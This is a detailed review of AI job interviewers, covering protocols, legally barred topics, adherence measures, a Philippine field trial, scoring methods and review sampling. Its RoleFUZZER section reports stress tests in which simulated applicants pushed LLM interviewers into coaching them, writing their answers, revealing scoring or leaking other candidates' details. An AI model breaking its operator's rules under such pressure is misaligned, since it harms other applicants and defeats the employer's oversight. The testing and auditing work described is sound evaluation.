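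Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, ran the comparison with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a controller, 24% of travel bookings, 9% of technical support conversations and 17% of insurance claims failed. With the whole procedure in the instructions, 11.5%, 0.5% and 5% failed. The controller sometimes ended a conversation early or repeated itself, once asking a customer the same question three times.

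The newer model probably explains part of the reversal, but the controllers also differed. Balaji's team used coded rules to choose the next step, while Dennis's team had an LLM choose it at every branching point, where a wrong choice could disrupt the rest of the conversation. A hiring controller can't avoid LLM choices entirely, because applicants answer in their own words. But an interview has few branches, so a wrong label usually affects only one probe.

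Results also depend on how well the parts work together. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) compared how fully five AI research interviewers covered 48 subtopics with simulated workers. The two that used a single LLM scored 0.89 and 0.93, while the three that divided the work among several LLM components scored 0.64, 0.90 and 0.98.

None of these studies measured whether every person heard the same words. Consistent wording is the best reason to use a controller in hiring, because a program limited to approved sentences cannot produce new ones. That advantage disappears if the controller only selects what to cover and the LLM writes the sentence, as in both customer service systems.

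### What adaptive questions add in survey and market research

The most direct comparison of fixed and adaptive questions comes from market research on windows and doors. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned homeowners to an AI that could probe freely (139 people) or to fixed spoken questions on the same platform (154 people). People interviewed by the AI talked for 8.1 minutes on average, against 4.3 for the others. They also covered more themes on three of the four topics, even after the researchers adjusted for length. On how they chose their windows, for example, they covered 7.3 themes against 5.9. The groups did not differ on the fourth topic, where the AI had only three turns and nearly everyone covered all the themes.

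The extra material did not improve prediction. The researchers gave an LLM each participant's background, questionnaire answers and interview, and had it predict how that person would rate advertisements. Accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.743 with the adaptive interviews and 0.742 with the fixed ones. This was a weak test, because background details alone gave about 0.73. Still, longer answers won't necessarily predict job performance better.

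What counts as a better answer also depends on the purpose. *AURA* (Tang and Shang, 2025) describes a survey chatbot that learns during each conversation which type of follow-up works best. The chatbot slightly raised a quality score made up of length, specificity, self-disclosure and emotion by asking for specifics 63% less often and using validating replies ten times as often. A job interviewer should do the reverse, because it needs specifics and should neither praise answers nor encourage applicants to reveal private matters.

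Even a fixed questionnaire needs some follow-ups. Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, built an AI interviewer that read American adults up to 123 survey questions word for word. In the first round, when someone answered "liberal" to a question that offered "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal", the system recorded "somewhat liberal" without asking which one the person meant. The team then changed it to ask. They found no universal setting for how strictly it should screen answers, because rejecting too many annoys people and accepting too many corrupts the data.

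*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, notes that none of the three studies it covers reported invented questions or questions out of order. That is encouraging, but the studies may not have counted such errors.

The participants in these settings were not competing for a job, so they had little reason to seek hints or make up an example. The large hiring experiment in the Philippines doesn't isolate the effect of follow-ups, because its main comparison, which covered 53,660 applications by Zhao and Wei's count, was between AI and human interviewers who could both ask them. An employer could run its own test by borrowing a control from *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, in which one group answered both adaptive follow-ups and four fixed ones that were the same for everyone. This separates the benefit of adapting the questions from the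 benefit of asking more of them.

For now, a controller with a few approved probes is the most sensible default for hiring. It gives applicants who answer briefly another chance to respond, while still limiting probing as research on human interviewers supports.

### A protocol for one competency

A protocol for attention to detail in the warehouse job might read as follows.

| Situation | What the interviewer says |
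|---|---|
| Core question | "Tell me about a time you found a mistake in an order or in other work. What was wrong, what did you do, and how did it turn out? Your example can come from a job, school or volunteering." |
| The answer does not say what the applicant personally did | Probe A: "What did you do, step by step?" |
| The answer does not say how things turned out | Probe B: "What happened after that?" |
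| The answer is complete, or the applicant has had each probe once | "Thank you. Here is the next question." |
| The applicant asks for a hint | "I can't suggest an answer. Take the time you need, or I can repeat the question." |
| The applicant asks to hear the question again | Repeats the last question word for word, up to twice, then offers it in writing |
| The applicant changes the subject | "You can raise that with a recruiter after the interview. Let's go back to the question." Then repeats the last question once |
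| The applicant volunteers a protected characteristic | "Thank you. Please go on with your example." If the example is already complete, goes to the next question |

If an answer lacks both the action and the result, the interviewer asks Probe A first. Repeating a question does not count as a probe, so an applicant with a bad phone line loses nothing by asking to hear it again.

The probes must not reveal the rating scale, so the interviewer asks "What happened after that?" rather than "Did you tell your shift lead?", which would reveal part of what earns the top score. The interviewer tells every applicant in the core question that examples from school or volunteering are welcome, because sharing this only in response to a request for a hint would benefit only the applicants who asked.

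The replies are deliberately flat. Under the rules that Ghate and colleagues wrote for their simulated interviewer, a remark such as "good example" is a partial breach because it tells the applicant how they are doing. Even a brief comment on volunteered personal information is also a partial breach. An interviewer that says "Thank you" after every answer gives the applicant no hint of how they are doing.

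### Topics the interviewer must not raise

Some American laws restrict what employers can ask job applicants. Others mainly restrict what employers do with the answers, but a rejected applicant can still use the question as evidence of disparate treatment. An AI interviewer should avoid both kinds of question, even in small talk.

| Topic to avoid | Legal reason | What the employer can usually ask |
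|---|---|---|
| Disability, illness, medication, past injury claims | The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars such questions before a job offer | Whether the applicant can do specific job tasks, with or without accommodation |
| Genetic tests, family medical history | The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars employers from requesting this information | Nothing on this topic |
| Pregnancy, family plans, childcare, marriage | Title VII prohibits sex discrimination, including discrimination over pregnancy | Whether the applicant can work the posted shifts |
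| Sexual orientation, gender identity | The Supreme Court held in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that firing someone over either is sex discrimination under Title VII | Nothing on this topic |
| Race, ancestry, birthplace, native language | Title VII prohibits discrimination by race, color and national origin | Whether the applicant speaks a language the job requires |
| Religion, religious holidays | Title VII prohibits religious discrimination | Whether the applicant can work the posted shifts, if the job needs them |
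| Age, year of graduation | The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over | Whether the applicant meets a legal minimum age |
| Citizenship | The Immigration and Nationality Act restricts discrimination by citizenship status | Whether the applicant is authorized to work in the United States |
| Union membership or sympathies | The National Labor Relations Act protects union activity | Nothing on this topic |
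| Criminal record, past pay | Many state and city laws limit or delay these questions | Depends on the location |

The ADA requires the most care, because an ordinary follow-up question can violate it. Before making an offer, an employer may not ask whether an applicant has a disability or how severe it is. The employer may describe the work, such as lifting 40-pound boxes, and ask whether the applicant can do it. After a conditional offer, the employer may ask medical questions if it asks them of everyone entering the same kind of job.

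The EEOC's 1995 guidance accepted questions about how many days an applicant was absent from a previous job, but not about how many days they were sick. The follow-up that the transcription error produced in the warehouse example, "Why did you miss that shift?", therefore does not belong on an approved list, because an honest answer may reveal an illness.

The ADA also requires reasonable accommodation during hiring. An applicant who is deaf or who stammers may need a different format, so the interviewer should tell everyone at the start how to request one. It should pass any request to a person without asking about the condition.

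### Checks during the interview

**Testing each sentence before the applicant hears it.** With a controller, the system can simply compare the next sentence with the approved text, which takes almost no time and raises no false alarms. If the LLM writes its own sentences, the system needs a looser test. A list of forbidden words is quick to check, but banning "children" would block a harmless question about packing children's car seats. A second LLM can judge the meaning instead. Adeseye's system already uses an LLM to check whether each new question rephrases an earlier one, and a similar check could look for forbidden topics.

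An LLM check adds delay because the system must finish writing a sentence and wait for the result before speaking. This can push a reply past EVA-Bench's 2.75-second limit. Some participants in the study by Wuttke and colleagues complained of waits of over five seconds even without such a check. During silences in the first round of the telephone survey, respondents and the AI each waited for the other to speak. The team fixed this by programming the AI to prompt people when the line went quiet.

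False alarms also add up over an interview. If the interviewer says 15 sentences and the check wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable ones, about 26% of interviews will have at least one false alarm. If 1% of sentences are real departures and the check catches 90% of them, it will catch 9 departures and wrongly block about 20 acceptable sentences in every 1,000 sentences.

People also disagree about borderline cases. In the study by Ghate and colleagues, which covered several roles besides interviewing, the automatic judge matched a human's grading 76% of the time, about as often as two humans matched each other. Agreement on clear breaches was 91%. It therefore makes sense to block only clear breaches and log doubtful cases for later review. When the system blocks a sentence, it should use approved wording instead, because asking the LLM to try again adds more delay and may fail again.

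To record every departure from the protocol, the log should hold the exact words the interviewer spoke, the audio, the label the LLM chose, any sentence the check blocked, and the versions of the model and protocol. Writing the log adds no noticeable delay. It will contain private information that applicants volunteered, so the employer has to restrict access.

A summary can't replace the full log of an interview. Gheyi and colleagues collected AI-written summaries instead of full conversations. Two of the 66 summaries covered a different topic from the interview named on the participant's questionnaire, and the researchers had no transcripts to help explain why. How much there is to review depends on the interviewer's design. The 246 interviews in *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) contained 3,690 follow-up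 questions written by an LLM. With a controller like the one above, a reviewer would need to approve only two probes per competency and could then focus on whether the LLM used them at the right times.

**Transferring the applicant to a person.** The interviewer should transfer an applicant who asks for a human or an accommodation, seems to be in distress, or has to repeat answers because the system keeps mishearing them. Gårdhus and colleagues acknowledge that their platform can't yet flag a remark about self-harm, and say it is suitable only for highly controlled settings. Transfers require staff who can take the call or phone back soon, and false alarms take up their time.

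Transfers to a human can also make the interviews less consistent. The person who takes over should follow the same protocol, and the employer should compare transfer rates across groups. If the speech recognizer makes more errors with some accents, applicants with those accents will be transferred more often, after a longer and more frustrating interview with the AI.

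## Measuring departures from the protocol

An employer that logs every interview in full can measure how closely each one followed the protocol. It needs more than one measure, because an interviewer may ask every required question but help the applicant answer, or stay neutral throughout but skip half the guide. The two most informative studies so far measured different things, and their results seem to conflict. In a field experiment with real applicants, an AI interviewer followed its guide more closely than human recruiters did. In a stress test with simulated applicants, one model broke a central rule of structured interviewing in four out of five conversations.

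### Five measures of adherence

Suppose the warehouse protocol has six required questions, numbered 1 to 6. In one interview the system asks 1, 2, 4, 3 and 6, in that order, and never asks 5. It rewords one question, uses four probes and once says "good example".

| Measure | Calculation | This interview |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Required questions asked, divided by required questions | 5/6, or 83% |
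| Order agreement | Correlation between the order asked and the order in the guide | 0.80 |
| Wording similarity | Share of questions asked word for word, or a similarity score | 4/5, or 80% |
| Probes per answer | Probes, divided by core questions answered | 4/5, or 0.80 |
| Breaches per interview | Number of things the protocol forbids, by severity | One partial, no clear |

To measure **coverage**, Jabarian and Henkel counted a topic only if the interviewer explicitly raised it and the applicant replied with at least three content words, including a keyword from a prepared list. This measure suits research on how much recruiters learn, but it mixes the interviewer's conduct with the applicant's. If the system asks the scripted question about a mistaken order word for word and the applicant says "I just fixed it", the topic may count as uncovered. The same can happen if the keyword is transcribed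 incorrectly. An auditor of the interviewer should count the questions it asked and report separately how many the applicant answered.

An auditor can measure **order agreement** with a statistic called Kendall's tau. The auditor takes every pair of questions asked, subtracts the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order, and divides by the total number of pairs. If an interviewer asks five questions and reverses only questions 3 and 4, nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, so the result is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. A perfect match scores 1 and a random order scores about 0. Skipped questions don't affect the result, so an interviewer that asks only two questions, in the right order, also scores 1. Some protocols shuffle the questions on purpose. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* notes that the telephone survey system built by Leybzon and colleagues could do this. For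 these protocols, the auditor should compare each interview with the order assigned to that person.

**Wording similarity** is easy to measure if the protocol fixes the wording, because a program can compare each question asked with the protocol's text. If an LLM words the questions, auditors can compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers calculated so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score for two embeddings *a* and *b*, treated as vectors, is their cosine similarity, a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Auditors need a baseline to interpret a score. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, where an LLM worded the questions anew for each participant, the average similarity was 0.61 for questions on the same topic and 0.34 for questions on different topics. Another embedding model would give different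 numbers.

Embeddings can also miss important differences between questions. "How many days were you absent?" and "How many days were you sick?" are close in meaning, but only the first is acceptable before a job offer.

Probes per answer is a better measure than probes per minute, because AI interviewers work faster than people. *Can AI interview?* reports that in written interviews, the AI took about 3 seconds to read an answer and write its next question, while human interviewers took about 39. The AI collected more than twice as many answers per minute. The average number of probes per answer doesn't show how the probes are distributed, though. An average of 0.80 could mean one probe on each of four answers out of five, or four probes on one answer and none on the other four. The auditor should therefore also count the answers that needed a probe under the protocol and didn't get one,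 and those that got one they didn't need.

**Breaches per interview** counts problems that the other measures miss. Zhao and Wei point out that a fluent conversation can still include irrelevant questions or go beyond what the applicant consented to. The auditor should report both the average number of breaches and the share of interviews with at least one. If one interview in 100 contains five breaches and the rest contain none, the average is 0.05 breaches per interview, but only 1% of interviews have a breach.

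### The field experiment in the Philippines

Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruiting company owned by the outsourcing group Teleperformance. Between March 7 and June 7, 2025, the company received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs and found 67,056 eligible. A computer then randomly assigned 40,103 to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

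The shared interview guide had up to 14 topics. It began with practical matters such as location and working hours, moved on to career goals, experience and education, and ended with details of the job and the applicant's questions. Under the guide, recruiters had considerable freedom and were asked to tailor follow-ups to each applicant, for example by asking about gaps in employment. According to the trial's public registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025), the AI followed a scripted conversation that imitated the recruiters' questions and follow-up strategies. Some of the difference in adherence may therefore come from the instructions the company gave the recruiters and the AI.

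After the interview, applicants took a test of language and analytical skills. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and when a recruiter had conducted the interview, the same recruiter decided whether to hire the applicant.

| Result | Measured among | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | All assigned applications | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | All assigned applications | 6.62% | 5.63% |
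| Still employed after a month | All assigned applications | 5.42% | 4.62% |
| Comprehensive interview | Interviews with transcripts | 42% | 39% |
| AI system failure | Interviews with transcripts | 7% | Not applicable |
| Felt discriminated against by gender | Survey respondents | 3.30% | 5.98% |

Differences as large as those in offers, starts and retention would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. Because assignment was random, this is strong evidence that switching to the AI interviewer raised all three. Jabarian and Henkel also report, in the abstract of their 2026 revision, that the productivity of the workers hired did not decline.

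The experiment can't show that closer adherence caused the improvement, because the two conditions also differed in other ways. Applicants could schedule an AI interview at any hour. About a quarter of applicants came to a recruitment center, where recruiters interviewed them face to face but the AI spoke to them by phone. Recruiters also judged the AI's interviews without having conducted them. Among applicants who came in person, recruiters scored the AI's interviews slightly higher than their own (2.01 against 1.90 on a three-point scale) but relied on those scores less. When the recruiter had conducted the interview, a score one standard deviation higher went with a chance of an offer about 9 percentage points higher, compared with about 4 points when the AI had conducted it.

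Deciding on a candidate also seems to take longer when the reviewer didn't conduct the interview. Among people who applied online and eventually started work, the median time from interview to decision was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a recruiter. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 with a recruiter, although that difference could be due to chance.

### How closely the interviews followed the guide

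The company shared transcripts for 34,109 applications, and Jabarian and Henkel used an LLM to label the speakers and identify the topics. AI interviews covered 6.78 topics on average, and human interviews covered 5.53. Half of the AI interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones.

These averages exaggerate how much recruiters strayed from the guide. Recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant did not meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace. The AI did this in about 7%. Ending an interview after a disqualifying answer lowers the topic count but may be what the employer wants. An auditor should therefore calculate coverage separately for completed interviews.

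The researchers classed an interview as comprehensive if it opened and closed naturally, covered at least eight topics and engaged the applicant. The AI's interviews were comprehensive more often, by three percentage points, a statistically reliable but small difference. More than half of its interviews were not comprehensive, often for reasons unrelated to how well it followed the guide. In 14% of cases the applicant was unavailable, in 12% the applicant was disengaged, and in 11% the phone connection failed. System crashes and refusals to talk to an AI accounted for another 12%.

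In interviews by human recruiters, each extra topic covered was associated with an increase of 3.6 percentage points in the chance of an offer. After the researchers accounted for test scores and other differences between applications, the increase fell to 0.7 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. The recruiter's decision may also affect how many topics are covered, because a recruiter who has already decided against an applicant has little reason to keep asking questions.

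The abstract of the 2026 revision describes the AI's interviews as more structured and consistent than the recruiters' while still responsive to each applicant, a combination that Jabarian and Henkel call "controlled variance". *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, a blog post about a January 2026 version of the study, gives more detailed figures:

| Measure | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
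|---|---|---|
| Topics in the guide covered | 45% | 38% |
| Correlation with the guide's order | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Similarity of questions to the guide | 0.59 | 0.43 |

These figures are second-hand and therefore provisional, but the coverage figures are close to those in the 2025 version, where the AI covered 6.78 of 14 topics (48%) and recruiters covered 5.53 (40%). If the order correlation is Kendall's tau, the AI asked roughly 77% of question pairs in the guide's order, compared with roughly 67% for recruiters. The AI would then have followed the guide more closely than recruiters on all three measures, but still departed from it often. That may be acceptable when a recruiter reviews every interview, but it would be poor for a system that scores applicants against each other.

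### Reported discrimination and the researchers' ties to the company

The discrimination figures come from a survey that the company sent to 19,200 applicants, of whom 2,764 (14%) completed it. In the survey, 62 people in the AI group and 22 in the human group reported discrimination. Jabarian and Henkel print these counts as 62 of 1,818 and 22 of 346, which would be 3.4% and 6.4%. The published percentages of 3.30% and 5.98% match exactly if 1,818 and 346 are the people who did not report discrimination, so the error is probably in the wording. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it is based on 84 reports from the small share of applicants who answered. The reports are also impressions, so we can't tell from them whether selection rates differed.

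On August 1, 2025, after the study had ended, Jabarian became the partner company's Chief AI Economist, an unpaid advisory role, and renewed a research partnership with it for five years. The paper discloses this and states that the company supplied the data but had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish. The researchers had registered the trial before it began, which makes it harder to choose favorable outcomes afterward. A replication at another company by researchers without such ties would still be valuable.

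The results may not apply to other kinds of jobs. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that today's voice AI is probably best suited to structured roles with many applicants.

### Simulated applicants who push back

Ghate and colleagues tested what happens when applicants want something the interviewer must refuse. Their system, RoleFUZZER, adapts fuzzing, a software testing method that feeds a program many generated inputs to find some that make it fail. Here the inputs are simulated applicants. The LLM GPT-5-mini invents and plays them, checks that they behave realistically, and grades the interviewer's replies.

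The interviewer in each test was a single LLM with written instructions to conduct a structured interview for a technology company. The researchers tested three models: Qwen3-32B from Alibaba, Gemma4-31B-it from Google and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. Each model held 240 conversations of up to eight turns. The judge graded every reply on four principles as full adherence, a partial deviation or a clear breach. The percentages below are the shares of conversations with at least one clear breach.

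| Principle | Example of a clear breach | Qwen3-32B | Gemma4-31B-it | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and neutrality | Asking whether the applicant has children | 6.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Structured assessment | Writing the applicant's answer or revealing how it will be scored | 81.1% | 11.1% | 19.0% |
| Confidentiality | Giving out information about other candidates | 3.4% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
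| Staying an assessor | Coaching the applicant or giving résumé advice | 44.5% | 9.4% | 5.5% |

Counting partial deviations as well raises the rates on structured assessment to 95.4% for Qwen, 27.2% for Gemma and 62.5% for Claude. All three models deviated at least partially from the assessor's role in more than 70% of conversations. Claude had fewer clear breaches of that role than Gemma but slightly more deviations overall, so the choice of threshold can change which model looks better.

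Breaches often came early. With Qwen, 12% of conversations had a clear breach of the principle under test by the first turn, 27% by the second and 47% by the seventh. Keeping interviews short therefore gives little protection. The study can't show whether adherence gets worse in longer interviews, because the conversations ended after eight turns.

### Why helpfulness gets in the way

Developers train LLMs partly by rewarding replies that people find helpful, but an interviewer often has to withhold help. Suppose an applicant says, "I'm blanking on this one. Could you walk me through an example?" A good assistant would supply one, but an interviewer that does so has written part of the answer it must assess, and other applicants will not get the same help.

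Ghate and colleagues found the same conflict in other roles. Qwen, acting as a tutor that was supposed to let students solve problems themselves, gave away solutions in 83.6% of conversations. The researchers suggest that a rule is harder to keep when it conflicts with what training has made the model do by default. The low rates of fairness breaches fit this explanation, since applicants rarely want an interviewer to ask about their children. But the study did not vary how the models were trained, so this remains a hypothesis.

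For an employer, this means "don't coach the applicant" needs more testing than "don't ask about religion", even though a question about religion may have worse legal consequences. It is another reason to use a controller with approved sentences.

### How well the automated judge agreed with people

Human annotators graded 80 conversations sampled from all five roles in the study. For the interviewer role, the judge agreed with them 89.8% of the time on whether a reply was a clear breach, but only 60.5% of the time on whether it deviated at all, the lowest agreement on deviations among the five roles. The clear-breach figures are therefore more reliable.

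An agreement rate of 89.8% doesn't by itself show that an automated judge can detect breaches. If nine replies in ten had no clear breach, a judge that never reported one would agree with people 90% of the time. An employer that uses an automated judge should therefore ask what share of the breaches identified by people it also caught, and what share of its reports people confirmed.

Across all roles, Ghate and colleagues found 13 cases in which the judge reported a clear breach that the annotators agreed was not one. In 10 of them, a real breach of the same principle had occurred earlier in the conversation, and the judge seems to have attributed it to a later reply. Such errors don't change the share of interviews with a breach, but they inflate the number of breaches per interview, so an employer that relies on an automated judge should give more weight to the share.

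### Why these are not ordinary breach rates

RoleFUZZER is designed to provoke failures, so the 81.1% figure doesn't measure how often Qwen3-32B would coach real applicants. It gives each simulated applicant a goal that conflicts with one of the interviewer's rules and instructs the applicant to push back when the interviewer deflects. In each round, the search also set aside between 45% and 60% of conversations for variations on scenarios that had already produced the most severe failures, so a different search schedule would have produced different rates.

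All three models are small, and the researchers ran them with as little reasoning as possible. An employer using a larger model, or allowing more reasoning, might see fewer breaches. The models also had to write every sentence themselves, without a controller.

These conversations are more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating rates. When the researchers varied a scenario that had caused a clear breach, Qwen broke the same principle again in 61% of the variations, Claude in 41% and Gemma in 22%, though the figures for Claude and Gemma come from only 14 and 9 variations. An employer can save the scenarios that caused breaches and rerun them whenever the vendor changes the model or its instructions.

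Simulated tests can reflect how AI interviewers behave with people. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) describes a simulation environment that reproduced findings from studies with human participants. People can also play difficult applicants. Before one of their interview studies, Wuttke and colleagues had research assistants impersonate respondents who behaved unusually and record the AI's mistakes on a checklist.

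### How both results can be true

The field experiment measured whether the interviewer asked what it was supposed to ask, while RoleFUZZER measured whether it said things it was not supposed to say, so a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The systems also differed: the Philippine AI followed a scripted path, while the models in RoleFUZZER had only written principles. RoleFUZZER did not include human interviewers, who might also give a nervous applicant a hint.

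The largest difference may be in the applicants. An employer's overall breach rate is

overall rate = q × b₁ + (1 − q) × b₀

where q is the share of applicants who push the interviewer to break a rule, b₁ is the breach rate in their interviews and b₀ is the rate in everyone else's. Suppose 2% of applicants push as hard as the simulated ones and the interviewer never breaches with the others. With Claude's rate of 19.0% for structured assessment, about 0.4% of all interviews would have a clear breach. With Qwen's 81.1%, the figure would be 1.6%. A model that fails most of the time under pressure can therefore look almost flawless in ordinary use.

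Neither study measured q. It is probably higher in hiring than in research interviews, and it could rise quickly if applicants share a request that works.

### Sampling interviews for review

An employer can estimate its own breach rate by having people review a random sample of interviews. Suppose reviewers check 300 and find no clear breaches. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

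p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The employer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of interviews reviewed gives approximately this upper limit.

| Interviews reviewed | Breaches found | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A campaign can contain breaches even if a sample of its interviews shows none. In a campaign of 10,000 interviews, a breach rate just under 1% would mean almost 100 applicants had a flawed interview. If the true rate were 0.4%, as in the example with Claude, a sample of 300 would still contain no breaches about 30% of the time.

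Listening to 300 interviews is manageable. The median AI interview in the Philippine experiment lasted 9.6 minutes, so 300 of that length would take 48 hours, and 3,000 would take 480 hours.

The 1% bound holds only under certain conditions:

- **The sample is random.** It must come from all interviews, including those that crashed or that applicants abandoned. If reviewers see only completed interviews, they will miss the applicants who left because something went wrong.
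- **Reviewers notice every breach.** If they catch only 80%, the bound rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%. They should listen to the audio as well as read the transcript.
- **The system stays the same.** If the vendor updates the model halfway through and reviewers check 150 interviews from each version, the bound for each is about 2%.

The bound also applies only to applicants as a whole. If 30 of the 300 interviews were with applicants who stammer, finding no breaches in those 30 would rule out only breach rates above about 10% for that group. Comparing groups, for instance on how often they get a probe, requires a larger sample or one that deliberately includes more people from small groups.

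Employers should spread the reviews over the whole campaign. If an update causes breaches in 10% of interviews and reviewers check 30 interviews a week, the chance of finding at least one breach in the first week is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Small weekly samples can therefore reveal a serious failure quickly. Combined, they also give a tighter bound on the rate of rare breaches, as long as the system does not change.

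An automated judge can help reviewers find more breaches for the same effort. Suppose it checks all 10,000 interviews and flags 400, and reviewers confirm a clear breach in 60 of those. They then check a random 300 of the 9,600 unflagged interviews and find no breaches. Up to about 95 of the unflagged interviews could still contain a breach, so the total is between 60 and about 155, or 0.6% to 1.6% of all interviews. Without the random sample, the employer could not estimate how many breaches the judge had missed.

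Complaints are a useful addition to sampling but can't replace it. During fieldwork, Wuttke and colleagues relied on respondents to flag problems with the AI interviewer. Job applicants can report a rude remark or a bad connection, but they can't know that the system skipped a question, and someone who received a hint has little reason to report it.

For some breaches, even a 1% rate is too high. If the interviewer asked 1% of 10,000 applicants about a disability before making an offer, the employer would have 100 possible violations of the ADA. A sample of 300 interviews would contain about three of them. For questions like these, the employer should check every sentence before the applicant hears it and use the sample to test whether that check works.

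## Turning answers into scores

Software scores interview answers in two main ways. A vendor can train a statistical model on answers that people have already rated, or give an LLM the anchored rating scale and have it rate each answer directly. The best evidence on how scores relate to job performance comes from trained models that predate today's LLMs, so it may not apply to LLM scoring.

### One answer scored both ways

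Suppose the warehouse applicant answers the question about a mistaken order with "A box was two short. I just fixed it and sent it out." On the employer's scale, an applicant who corrects the error gets a 3, and one who also traces the cause and tells the shift lead gets a 5.

Liff, Mondragon and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, describe how the interview company HireVue built trained models for 15 competencies:

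1. Thirty trained evaluators rated recorded answers from real applicants on five-point anchored scales. At least two people rated each answer, and a typical competency had more than 2,000 answers.
2. Software transcribed each answer and turned the text into numbers. Some recorded which words appeared. Another 768 came from RoBERTa, a language model that represents words according to their context.
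3. A method called ridge regression gave each number a weight, so that the weighted sum came as close as possible to the human ratings.

In symbols, the score is b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is a number taken from the text and each w is its weight. Training chooses the weights that minimize

Σ(human rating − score)² + λΣw²

The second term keeps the weights small so the model doesn't memorize its examples. HireVue added a further penalty for score differences by sex, race and age. A heavier penalty narrows those differences but makes the scores match the human ratings less closely.

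For example, such a model might start the warehouse answer at an average of 3.0 (the numbers here are invented), subtract 0.7 because answers with so little detail usually got low ratings, and add 0.2 for wording typical of better answers, giving a score of 2.5. The model doesn't compare the answer with the rating scale, so the score means only that people rated similar answers about 2.5.

An LLM instead receives the question, the scale and the transcript. It might return a 3 and quote "I just fixed it", because the applicant corrected the error but didn't mention the cause or the shift lead. An employer can rewrite the scale and use it the same day, whereas a trained model would need new human ratings. The LLM can also give a reason for its score, but a plausible reason may not be what produced the score.

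Both methods also inherit the speech recognizer's errors, which can be more common for some demographic groups, as Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*.

### How well trained models predict performance

Liff and colleagues tested the HireVue models in five organizations, on 1,124 people whose job performance the employers had measured. The average correlation between interview score and performance was 0.24, with the five results ranging from 0.20 to 0.27. The measures of performance included customer satisfaction for 259 call center agents and a supervisor's three-point rating of maintenance workers after three months on the job.

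The 0.24 is uncorrected, so it should be compared with the uncorrected estimate of 0.32 for structured interviews rated by people, rather than the corrected estimate of 0.42. The gap between 0.24 and 0.32 may not come from the scoring, because nobody independently rated the interviews in the five organizations, and the jobs and performance measures differed from those in the older studies.

The models' scores correlated at 0.66 with the evaluators' average ratings. Those ratings had a reliability of only 0.66, so even a perfect model's correlation with them could not have exceeded about 0.81, the square root of 0.66. When applicants answered questions on the same competency again, an average of 44 days later, their two scores correlated at 0.72.

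The models were less successful at telling competencies apart. Scores for different competencies correlated at 0.58 on average, and the communication score correlated more strongly with scores for other competencies than with human ratings of communication. An employer therefore shouldn't treat a small gap between an applicant's "composure" and "dependability" scores as evidence of a real strength or weakness.

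Four of the study's five authors worked for HireVue, and the team did not register its analysis in advance. Still, the study used real applicants and real performance data, which most research on AI scoring lacks. It covered only recorded one-way interviews.

### How consistently LLMs rate answers

When an LLM scores interview answers, the choice of model and the wording of the instructions become part of the measuring instrument. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) reports that Stockdale, Hickman and Liu (2026) investigated how the model, the instructions and the design of the evaluation affect LLM interview scores.

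*Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* (Sylvara, Wang and colleagues) tested both scoring methods on text interviews that a chatbot conducted with 130 students and 88 working adults. The LLM received no rated examples, yet its personality scores performed about as well as human ratings. However, scores for different traits overlapped so much that the scoring method seemed to influence them more than the traits did. People also wrote much less to the chatbot than they said to human interviewers, so any scorer had less evidence to use.

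An employer also needs to know whether an LLM would rate the same answer the same way each time. In *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate ten sample interview answers for software engineering jobs. The models rated each answer 10 to 50 times under each set of conditions, producing 4,600 ratings in all. Repeat reliability ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4-pro, where 1 means that all the variation in ratings comes from the answers rather than from chance. The researchers had set the temperature to 0 or the lowest available value, so a low temperature does not guarantee repeatable scores.

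Models also disagreed with each other. GPT-5.4-pro always rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire", while GPT-5.4-mini always rated the same answers "Leaning Hire". A vendor that switches between versions of one company's model could therefore change who advances, even with the same rating scale. Employers can guard against this by keeping a set of human-rated answers and rescoring it before every model change.

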